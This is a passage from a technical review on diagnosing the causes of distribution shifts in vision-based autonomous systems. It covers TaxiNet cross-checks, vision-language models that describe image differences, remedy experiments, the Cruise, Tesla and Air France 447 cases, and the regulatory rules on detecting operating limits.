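These methods are easier to apply to airspeed than to images. Three airspeed systems measure the same number, and engineers know how large their normal errors are. Obstacle detectors produce lists of objects, and software has to decide which entries refer to the same object before comparing them. Neural networks with similar training data may also make the same mistakes. Similarly, ice can block several identical airspeed probes at once, which is one reason designers also use dissimilar equipment. For a vehicle, radar is often a better check on a camera than a second camera is, since darkness and glare affect both cameras.

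### From "the camera" to a cause

In the Apollo graph, the failure mode for the camera module is "out-of-distribution sample". Identifying it is localisation, in the levels of diagnosis used earlier. It narrows the problem to the camera detector, but the cause could be nightfall, fog, an unfamiliar animal or a turned camera.

The team marked the "out of distribution" failure mode as active whenever the detector's output was wrong, whether or not the image was unlike the training data. A correct identification therefore meant only that the camera detector had made a mistake.

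A graph can come closer to the cause if its failure modes are causes and its tests have different scopes. Antonante and colleagues note that designers can include existing monitors as tests, so calibration tests could be among them. On the taxiing aircraft, three tests might be enough to separate some of the faults that the image and output monitors confused:

- **Network heading:** compare TaxiNet's heading estimate with the inertial heading, measured relative to the runway's known direction.
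- **Inertial heading:** compare the inertial heading with the direction of travel from satellite positions on a straight stretch.
- **Camera angle:** compare the point from which the scene expands in the image with the point expected for a straight camera.

| Fault | Network heading | Inertial heading | Camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera turned by 2° | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Network misjudges heading at a new airport | Fail | Pass | Pass |
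| Inertial heading wrong by 2° | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Nobody appears to have tested this design on TaxiNet, but it shows how cross-checks could distinguish a turned camera from a network that is wrong by the same 2 degrees. The camera-angle test can tell them apart because it uses the images but not TaxiNet. It can also tell a turned camera from a turned aircraft because it measures the camera's angle relative to the direction of travel rather than the runway.

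The inertial sensor can help check the camera even if it isn't good enough to replace it. For example, a heading accurate to half a degree would reveal a turn of 2 degrees, but it wouldn't show how far the aircraft is from the centreline.

The table covers three faults listed in advance. If dusk makes TaxiNet overestimate the heading by 2 degrees, the tests give the same results as for the new airport. A light sensor or the time of day could distinguish dusk from a new airport, but fog and a wet runway would each need a further test. If nobody has listed the cause, the graph can at best return the "unknown failure mode", and a person has to look at the images.

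## Can a vision-language model describe what changed?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Its training data cover much of what people photograph and write about, so engineers don't have to give it a fixed list of factors. They can ask it why one scene is unusual, or how images from before and after an alarm differ. Explaining a distribution shift requires the comparison, because a single scene can show at most an anomaly.

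### Reasoning about a single scene

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for scenes whose parts are familiar but whose combination is not, such as a truck carrying traffic lights. Twice a second, an object detector converts the camera image into a list of objects and their surroundings. A language model then answers fixed questions about each object, such as whether it is common on roads and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The model then classifies the scene as normal or anomalous, and its answers serve as the explanation.

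In the CARLA simulator, the monitor detected 92% of 50 anomalies and raised false alarms on 22% of ordinary observations. The scoring was lenient, since a single alarm while the anomaly was in view counted as a detection. But under the same rule, a standard detector with a 21% false-alarm rate found only 48% of the anomalies, so lenient scoring doesn't explain the monitor's higher detection rate.

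The object detector caused many of the errors. It sometimes reported a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard when there was no billboard. When the monitor was given correct object lists, it found every anomaly and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%. The language model also made mistakes, such as flagging a building by the road because it might block the view. In two such cases, listing the same objects in a different order reversed the model's verdict, so its explanations are weak evidence about the scene.

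The monitor was almost useless for detecting faults in the car's perception. On ordinary drives, it raised an alarm for 9% of the perception system's errors and for 42% of the observations without errors. The language model's input was a list of objects, with no information about blur or camera angle, so it couldn't have recognised a crooked camera.

### How much the delay matters

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) separates detecting an anomaly from reasoning about it. A small model converts each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with embeddings from ordinary operation. If the observation is unusual, a larger language model decides whether the vehicle should continue or switch to a fallback, such as landing elsewhere. Until the larger model responds,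 the flight planner keeps the vehicle on a path from which it can still carry out the fallbacks.

A drone's onboard computer produced an embedding in 0.028 seconds, while answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a network took 3.10 and 18.88 seconds. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second covers 94 metres in the time GPT-4 took, and if it points 2 degrees away from the runway's direction, it drifts 3.3 metres sideways, more than twice Boeing's limit. In 500 simulated drone scenarios, planning for the delay raised the rate of successful recoveries from 23% to 100%, but the simulation assumed that answers took at most 1.5 seconds.

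The fast stage can also wrongly flag a new place as a hazard. When Sinha and colleagues used embeddings of whole images and stored only images from other routes, the false-alarm rate in CARLA rose from 5% to 57%.

Newer work does the slow reasoning before an emergency. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* that a vision-language query can still take up to several seconds. During normal flight, their system uses a vision-language model to mark possible landing sites and stores the results. A language model also lists types of danger in advance, such as "Near Human". In an emergency, the software only has to compare descriptions of the surroundings with that list.

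With ten types of danger, this method had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe descriptions) of 90% to 97% in three settings. The best model queried at run time scored 83% to 87%. The method's accuracy depends on the embedding model. On data from a walking robot, it scored 90% with one embedding model but 73% and 66% with the other two. The method also goes back to using a fixed list, although a language model writes it.

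These systems choose a response and don't need to name a physical cause. Their delays hardly matter for explaining a shift between runs, because the alarm takes many runs to trigger.

### Comparing two sets of images

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, introduced a method called VisDiff, which works as follows:

1. **Sample.** It draws 20 random images from each set, and a vision-language model writes a caption for each.
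2. **Propose.** A language model receives the captions and proposes differences. The method repeats these two steps with new samples.
3. **Score.** A third model, CLIP, measures how well every image in both full sets matches each proposal.
4. **Rank.** The method ranks the proposals by AUROC, here the probability that a random image from the target set matches the proposal better than one from the reference set.

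On the hardest test pairs, such as people practising yoga in the mountains versus people meditating there, the top proposal scored 61% for accuracy and the best of the top five scored 80%, with half credit for partial matches.

*Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to driving. The software cuts out each object, such as a pedestrian, with a margin around it. A newer vision-language model can then compare the cut-outs without captions. The top proposal scored 73% on web images, but only 56% and 64% on two collections from vehicle cameras, whose images are often small, blurred or too dark. These figures are approximate because a language model graded the proposals, and it gave the same score as a person only 80.3% of the time.

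As the team added unrelated images to both sets, accuracy stayed roughly stable until those images outnumbered the original ones, then fell quickly. None of the versions reliably described very rare differences. The method should therefore describe nightfall, which darkens every later image, more reliably than fog that becomes three times as common but still appears in only 6% of images.

Some of the proposed differences weren't real. When the team shuffled pairs of image sets until they were statistically identical, a version without the separate ranking step still named the original difference in 35% of cases. It probably recognised two kinds of image in the mixture and described each as if it belonged to one set. Ranking over all the images largely prevents this, because a description then matches both shuffled sets equally well on average. After a false alarm from a shift detector, the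 two sets also have no real difference, so the software should be able to answer that it found none.

The best evidence for open-ended description comes from a comparison of pedestrians in Singapore and Boston. Truetsch and colleagues found support for all top eight proposed differences in the dataset's labels and in outside sources such as climate statistics. Five concerned construction work, which nobody had told the system to look for. A company moving its cars from Boston to Singapore could use this finding to check how well the cars detect construction workers. However, some of the proposed differences had an AUROC of only about 0.54, so they described slight tendencies.

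### A turned camera and nightfall in words

Suppose an engineer gives such a method taxiing images from before and after each of the two changes.

| Change | Plausible description | Another cause that fits | Measurement that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightfall | "Runway at night" | Exposure fault | Clock and light sensor |
| Camera turned 2° to the left | "Runway slightly further right", or no difference | Aircraft turned 2° to the left | Camera angle relative to direction of travel |

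The method would probably describe nightfall correctly, because darkness affects the whole image and people often mention it in captions. When Dunlap and colleagues compared two collections of pier photographs, the top difference was "Body of water at night". But the model might also output "at night" for noon images darkened by an exposure fault, because night is a much more common reason for a dark photograph.

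The camera turned by 2 degrees is harder to detect because the distant scene moves by only about 35 pixels, or about 6 if the software shrinks the image from 1,280 to 224 pixels wide. The aircraft's heading also varies between runs. If its standard deviation is 5 degrees, the difference between the averages of two samples of 20 images has a standard error of 1.6 degrees, so even a perfect observer could easily miss the turn. With a standard deviation of 1 degree, the standard error is 0.3 degrees and the turn would be clear. Cutting out objects, as Truetsch and colleagues do, would remove most of this evidence because a cut-out doesn't show where the object was in the image.

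Vision-language models have also done badly on tests of camera movement. In *Lost in Space?*, Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of indoor photographs and asked which of two descriptions matched the camera's movement. GPT-5 scored 0.66 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50. People scored 0.91, and software that matches points between images scored 0.99. The smallest camera turns were about 15 degrees. Swapping the two photographs should reverse the answer, but GPT-5's answer reversed only 59.7% of the time.

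GPT-5 did better when the camera moved in only one way, averaging 0.90, but it scored only 0.46 when the camera rotated around its viewing direction. The long horizon at a runway might make this rotation easier to recognise, but Deng and colleagues tested only indoor scenes.

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer results on detecting rotation are better. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested 12 models on pairs of images in which an object might have turned. Their average accuracy at detecting whether it had turned was 87.8%, and the strongest were almost perfect. The models were much weaker at estimating fine angles. A current model might therefore notice a large camera turn, but an engineer who needs to measure a 2-degree turn should use geometric software.

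### Tests with bad weather, darkness and noise

An engineer can also ask a model which operating conditions are present. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 2,320 images of 232 concepts, including 12 kinds of weather and 42 conditions that could cause trouble, such as signs that are hard to read. Adding a concept requires only a new definition and no retraining, so the list is much easier to extend than a set of trained factor monitors. *VLA-Scope* (2026), by contrast, trains a classifier to assign unfamiliar robot inputs to predefined categories.

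The team got the best results by defining each concept in the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning and dividing the task among five specialist roles, such as a weather expert. Each test image had only one label, so the team could measure how often a model found the labelled condition, but not how often it reported conditions that were absent. Most of the images showed daytime scenes, so the results provide little evidence of how well the models detect nightfall.

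Other tests deliberately degrade the images. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses glare, fog, motion blur and a partly blocked lens, while *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) uses blur, low light and occlusion at several strengths. Both test whether models still interpret the road correctly. A model could do well on such a test by ignoring dirt on the lens, but a diagnostic monitor has to report it.

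*Understanding Degradation with Vision Language Model* (2026) comes closer to diagnosis by training a model to identify the type of degradation and estimate its physical parameters. The model also receives edge maps and frequency spectra, which show how much fine detail an image contains. These inputs could preserve traces of blur that an ordinary caption omits.

Explanations can remain fluent after the images have become too poor to support them. *Lost in Fog* (2026) studies a driving model that produces a planned path and a verbal explanation, with a monitor that uses the explanations to detect bad paths. Under severe image noise, the monitor found only 63.3% of the bad paths and had a false-alarm rate of 27.1%. The paper suggests that when the visual information is weak, the language part of the model uses phrases common in text instead. The monitor also had the advantage of comparing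 each noisy image with a clean copy, which a vehicle wouldn't have.

A model's internal features may contain more information than its answers. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), two unmodified models labelled only 4.6% and 39.1% of unsafe cases in CARLA as unsafe. A classifier trained on their internal features, with a calibrated threshold, raised these rates to 89.6% and 88.4%. Part of the increase comes from the calibration, which aims to catch about 90% of unsafe cases. The resulting monitor outputs a label without an explanation, so it lacks the main advantage of using a language model.

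### How to check a proposed explanation

"The new images are darker because night has fallen" contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the images are darker, and the second is that night is the reason.

A separate detector can check a difference that a vision-language model describes. VisDiff's output suggested that two image-recognition networks made more mistakes on photographs with people. Dunlap and colleagues used a detector to find the people, and one network's accuracy was 67.2% on photographs with people and 70.0% on those without. This confirmed that people and mistakes tend to occur together, but not that people caused the mistakes, since photographs with people might also be more cluttered.

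If a method makes 30 proposals and each has a 5% chance of passing a statistical test when there is no difference, 1.5 of them will pass on average. The best proposals should be tested again on new taxi runs, which would remove most of these false positives.

An explanation may also contain details that aren't in the image. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) proposes a score for how faithfully an explanation matches the image. In one example, a model invented shadows to support its answer about the time of day and failed to mention the time on a clock. Such a score could detect invented runway lights in a description of nightfall, but not a wrong cause if every visible detail were correct.

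Checking the cause usually requires information from outside the images. A clock and a light sensor can test whether night has fallen, and geometric calibration tests can check whether a camera has turned. Dunlap and colleagues' method described the photographs in a newer version of the ImageNet collection as "photos taken from Instagram". They suggested, but did not confirm, that later upload dates were responsible. Testing this explanation would take evidence beyond the photographs' style, such as upload records.

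Engineers can also test an explanation by changing only the suspected cause in a simulator, as Fremont and colleagues did with the aircraft's shadow. These tests are necessary because plausible explanations can be wrong. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), a taxiing aircraft was safer at night from some starting positions, because a runway marking that caused the network to make errors in the morning wasn't visible. From another position, the network failed to detect the centreline at night and steered the aircraft off the runway.

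Shadows don't always disrupt TaxiNet either. An afternoon shadow did in Fremont and colleagues' tests, but an evening shadow had little effect in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024). A language model that relies on the general rule that darkness and shadows impair cameras would be right in some of these cases and wrong in others.

A simpler test is to edit the stored images. If the proposed difference is "the runway is 35 pixels further right", an engineer can shift the old images by that amount, crop the edges of both sets and train a classifier to tell old from new. If its accuracy on separate runs falls to about 50%, the classifier has found no further difference. If it can still tell them apart, something else has changed, perhaps the light. Even an accuracy of exactly 50% would confirm only the visible difference, not its cause.

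## Does knowing the cause lead to a better response?

Knowing the cause of a shift helps most with responses that take days, such as repairs, and least with those that take seconds, such as braking. If camera images suddenly become unfamiliar, an aircraft on the ground can stop before anyone knows whether dusk or a loose bolt is responsible, but a mechanic needs to know the cause to decide whether to replace the camera.

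### What each response requires

According to Hindy and colleagues, a dangerous anomaly should trigger an immediate fallback, while the response to a distribution shift can wait for later runs. Hodge and colleagues describe an "update strategy" that covers both kinds of response. Developers write it before deployment, and it specifies the immediate action after an alert, how to assess the alert's impact and how to correct the problem.

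For the taxiing aircraft, the main options are:

| Response | Time available | What the responder has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Brake to a stop | Seconds | The network's estimates may be wrong, and this is a safe place to stop |
| Steer by another system | Seconds | Which sensor is unreliable and which still works |
| Repair the camera | Hours or days | The fault is in the camera and not in the scene |
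| Retrain the network | Days or weeks | Which conditions the training data lack |

An aircraft moving at 5 metres per second stops within 12.5 metres if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. If it points 2 degrees away from the runway's direction, it moves about 0.4 metres sideways over that distance. So whatever has happened to the camera, the aircraft will stop before it crosses Boeing's 1.5-metre limit, unless it is already near that limit.

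To switch to another steering system, an aircraft needs to know which part of the current one is affected, but usually not the physical cause. Satellite positioning works equally well after nightfall and after a knock to the camera, so the aircraft can use it in either case.

### The right remedy and the wrong one

In Experiment 2, Hindy and colleagues measured how much the choice of remedy matters. They used the simulated aircraft again, with either increasing image noise or a new airport. When one of their diagnostic monitors raised an alarm, they applied a remedy and continued for 100 more samples.

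The right remedy for noise was to replace the sensor. For the new airport, it was weighted retraining, which gives the most recent samples more influence. Each served as the wrong remedy in the other case. The third remedy tested was generic retraining, in which all samples count equally. The table shows the mean squared error of the network's estimates over 100 trials. The error before the shift was 0.17.

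| Action after the alarm | Error with sensor noise | Error at the new airport |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Generic retraining | 0.549 | 0.430 |
| Wrong remedy | 0.428 | 0.759 |
| Right remedy | 0.175 | 0.225 |

The right remedy removed 99% of the added error from noise and 91% of the added error at the new airport. Generic retraining removed only about half in each case. The score combines cross-track and heading errors, so it doesn't show how far the aircraft would stray from the centreline.

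The wrong remedy worked much better in one case than in the other. Replacing a working sensor at the new airport barely helped, but weighted retraining on noisy images removed 64% of the added error. It even did better than generic retraining, so an engineer could do fairly well without a diagnosis by always choosing weighted retraining.

Suppose the two shifts are equally common. The average error after each policy would then be:

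| Policy | Average error |
|---|---|
| Always the right remedy | 0.200 |
| Always weighted retraining | 0.327 |
| Always sensor replacement | 0.467 |
| Always generic retraining | 0.490 |

Diagnosis still gives the best result, but its advantage over the best fixed policy is less than half its advantage over generic retraining. If the engineer misdiagnosed both shifts equally often, always choosing weighted retraining would be better than diagnosing once the error rate exceeded about 32%. The monitors made no mistakes in Experiment 1, where the shifts started early. But the rough calculation for sensor noise that starts after 100 quiet runs gave an error rate above 25%, which is close to that limit.

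A remedy that partly works can also hide the fault. If the engineer mistakes a failing sensor for a new airport and retrains the network, the error falls by half and the problem may seem nearly solved, while the sensor keeps getting worse. Replacing a working sensor is an easier mistake to notice, because the error stays high and the engineer knows to look for another cause.

### What the simulated repairs leave out

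Replacing the sensor brought the error back to almost exactly its earlier value, so the simulation apparently just returned to images without noise. In a real replacement, the mechanic might mount the new camera at a slightly different angle, or a damaged cable might add the same noise to the new camera's images. The aircraft would also be out of service during the repair.

Retraining is easier in simulation too. At a real airport, someone would have to collect true positions first, and the aircraft would need another way to steer in the meantime.

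Neither experiment included a turned camera, where the wrong remedy could cause new errors. Suppose a camera has turned by 2 degrees and an engineer retrains the network using true headings. The network learns to correct for the turn, and its estimates improve. If a mechanic later straightens the camera, the estimates will be wrong by 2 degrees in the opposite direction.

If the airline installed the retrained network on all of its aircraft, it would correct the estimates on one but make them worse on every aircraft whose camera was straight. Before retraining a shared network, an engineer therefore needs to know at least whether the change affects one aircraft or all of them.

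### Repairs after an alarm or on a schedule

Experiment 3 compares the monitors with scheduled maintenance over 1,000 simulated taxi runs. Shifts of either kind start at random, on average every 50 or 100 runs. Scheduled maintenance applies both remedies at fixed intervals, while the monitors trigger one remedy and only after an alarm. Hindy and colleagues made the shifts severe enough that the aircraft leaves the runway if 45 runs pass without a remedy, and they count this as a crash.

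| Mean runs between shifts | Runs between services | Error, monitors | Error, schedule | Crashes, monitors | Crashes, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.259 | 0.301 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.281 | 0.248 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.377 | 0.378 | 0 | 3.5 |

When services were twice as frequent as shifts, the schedule had a lower average error than the monitors but still allowed 3.8 crashes. The average error can be low even if a few shifts go uncorrected long enough to cause a crash, so the crash count matters more for safety.

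Some of these differences in error may be due to chance. The schedule has no effect on the monitors, so their error should be the same in the first two rows, but it was 0.259 in one and 0.281 in the other. That 0.022 difference is about two-thirds of the schedule's advantage in the second row.

The first crash figure, 5.6, is about what we would expect. About 10 shifts occur in 1,000 runs, and a shift causes a crash if it starts more than 45 runs before the next service. With a service every 100 runs, this should happen to 55% of the shifts, or 5.5 of them. With a service every 50 runs, only 10% of shifts should cause a crash, which gives about 1 crash in the second row and 2 in the third. The reported numbers are 3.8 and 3.5, and the paper doesn't explain why they are higher. By the same reasoning, a service at least every 45 runs would prevent all crashes, but it would mean a lot of unnecessary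 work.

The lack of crashes with the monitors is also hard to explain given the score they use. After 100 quiet runs, a monitor typically needs at least 44 right picks in a row to raise an alarm, just within the limit of 45. With shifts every 100 runs on average, about 37% of quiet periods should last longer than 100 runs. The team probably had to restart the scores from time to time to prevent every crash, but the paper doesn't mention this.

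Experiment 3 mainly tests detection. A single monitor that triggered both remedies at every alarm would probably have prevented the same crashes. Diagnosis helps by reducing the number of remedies applied. With 10 shifts, targeted repair takes about 10 remedies, applying both at every alarm takes 20, and a service every 50 runs takes 40. Hindy and colleagues argue that applying every remedy each time is costly and inefficient, but they don't give costs. If a new camera were cheap and retraining ran automatically overnight, an airline might reasonably do both.

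### Cruise: the wrong manoeuvre after a collision

Three accidents and investigations show how diagnosing a problem can affect the response to it in service. None involved the kind of monitor described here, so they are comparisons rather than tests of shift detectors.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the company's software chose what to do after a collision based on the road users involved, the place of impact and the apparent severity. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

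The car braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. The software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over with the pedestrian underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 miles per hour, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. By then she had fallen out of the lidar's view.

Cruise later published a summary of the technical investigation by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent found that the car had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before the other driver hit her. It also found a contributing error in the mapping software, which failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane and so had no need to move over.

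Pulling over and staying put were both fallbacks meant to reduce risk. The software chose to pull over, which was harmful, because its diagnosis was wrong. Cruise changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. The company estimated that without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Making the car stay still by default after any possible contact with a pedestrian, until someone had checked underneath, might also have prevented the dragging. This default would have applied whether the software classified the impact as frontal or lateral. The car would still have needed to recognise that a pedestrian might be involved, but that is easier than determining where the impact occurred.

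### Tesla: cameras in glare and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software can detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras. The software is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must take over if it fails. Tesla began removing radar from its perception system in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. A separate degradation detection system is supposed to warn the driver when visibility is too poor.

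NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 and in March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's own analysis suggests that a later update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine.

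NHTSA had not closed the investigation or announced a recall by early December. It had sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in July, and its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash on 13 October, still describes the investigation as an engineering analysis.

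The alleged defect is a failure to detect and warn. Telling the drivers that glare or dust was the cause would not have helped them if the message had appeared only an instant before impact. A driver needs about one second to react, and at 100 kilometres per hour a car travels 28 metres in that time.

The cause matters more when choosing what the car itself should do. NHTSA notes in its July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that a car can correct some visibility problems without help. Wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and a different exposure setting with light shining into the camera. None of these removes fog or airborne dust, so the car has to slow down or hand over to the driver. Software that detected only "poor visibility" could not determine which response to use.

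In addition to the number of alerts, NHTSA therefore asks Tesla which conditions the software recognises, which it can't recognise, how it classifies them and how much time passes between recognition, alert and handover. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The colour and chime matter because an alert that correctly identifies the problem can still fail if the driver doesn't notice it.

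### Air France 447: lost airspeeds without a procedure

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections.

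Eleven seconds later, one of the two copilots in the cockpit said that they had lost the speeds. They knew which information had failed, but not why. The flight computers had detected the inconsistent airspeeds, but the cockpit didn't clearly display this, and no alert identified ice as the cause.

The pilots didn't need to know about the ice to respond correctly. The standard procedure for unreliable airspeed is to hold a known pitch angle and engine power, which works whether ice, insects or an electrical fault has disabled the probes. BEA found that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with that procedure. The copilots had not trained for that procedure at high altitude.

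The aircraft climbed and then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. BEA found that the crew never diagnosed the stall and so did nothing that could have ended it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the airspeed readings failed.

A useful alert would therefore have linked the symptom to an action, for example "airspeed unreliable, set pitch and power". This would have localised the fault without attributing it to a cause. The physical cause mattered later, when engineers had to prevent ice from blocking the probes of other aircraft. The accident also shows the limits of handing control to people as a fallback, because the pilots had to take on a difficult task when their instruments were least reliable.

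### What regulators require

Aviation and road-vehicle rules mostly require a system to detect that it has reached its limits, not to explain why. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution, and to inform users when they don't. It also asks them to record enough data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. The guidance is not binding, and it covers systems that assist people or work with them, not fully autonomous ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety contains principles and plans but no specific requirement for ODD monitoring.

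Existing US and European rules for cockpit alerts come closer to requiring a diagnosis. Alerts in large aeroplanes must give the crew the information they need to identify the abnormal condition and decide what to do. In an airliner with a system like TaxiNet, the alert "camera guidance unreliable, steer manually" could probably meet that standard without naming a cause such as dusk or a loose camera mount.

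The European Union's 2022 rules require fully automated road vehicles to recognise when they no longer meet the conditions of their ODD. These conditions can include rain, fog, light and time of day, so a vehicle has to monitor several possible causes of a shift. It doesn't have to work out which of them, if any, has made its cameras unreliable. A camera knocked out of position would come under the separate requirement to detect faults.

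UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping requires the vehicle to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and to compensate, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. The vehicle must also record why it asked the driver to take over, but only in broad categories such as planned event, unplanned event or system failure.

US federal oversight of driving software has relied mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls. California has required companies to certify that their driverless cars can't operate autonomously outside their declared ODD. In the Tesla case, NHTSA is examining whether the software detects a degraded state and warns the driver appropriately. A warning could be appropriate even if the software doesn't distinguish glare from dust. None of these rules requires a vehicle to identify the physical cause of a distribution shift.

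### Is a cautious fallback enough?

The case against attribution is convincing for the first few seconds after an alarm on a quiet taxiway, if the vehicle can always stop or hand over control when its inputs look unfamiliar. A fallback works immediately and covers causes that nobody listed, while diagnosis takes time and can be wrong, as it was with Cruise's software.

The case for responding without knowing the cause is weaker where no single fallback is always safe. An aircraft that stops on a runway may be in the path of a landing aircraft, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. The system then has to choose a fallback based on what still works. A drone with a failed camera might still be able to land at a mapped site using satellite positioning, but not if the satellite receiver has failed. As with the airspeed procedure, the system needs only enough diagnosis to rule out the unsafe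 options.

Fallbacks also carry risks. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for harmless glare may be hit from behind. If the designers raise the alarm threshold to prevent this, the car may not react to glare that hides the vehicle ahead. NHTSA asks Tesla how it reduced unnecessary braking related to poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the software to miss more real problems.

The argument is weakest after the vehicle has stopped, because a distribution shift persists. If dusk causes TaxiNet to fail, the aircraft will need the fallback again the next evening, and so will every other aircraft that uses TaxiNet. Someone has to decide when each aircraft can use the network again.

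When to stop using TaxiNet, and on which aircraft, depends on the cause. If a camera has turned, the airline should stop using TaxiNet on that aircraft at all hours until a mechanic straightens the camera, but it can keep using TaxiNet on the others. If dusk is the cause, the airline should stop using TaxiNet on every aircraft in the evening and can resume in the morning. An airline that mistakes the turned camera for dusk will let TaxiNet steer that aircraft with a crooked camera the next day. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will stop using TaxiNet on one sound aircraft and keep using it on the rest in the dark.
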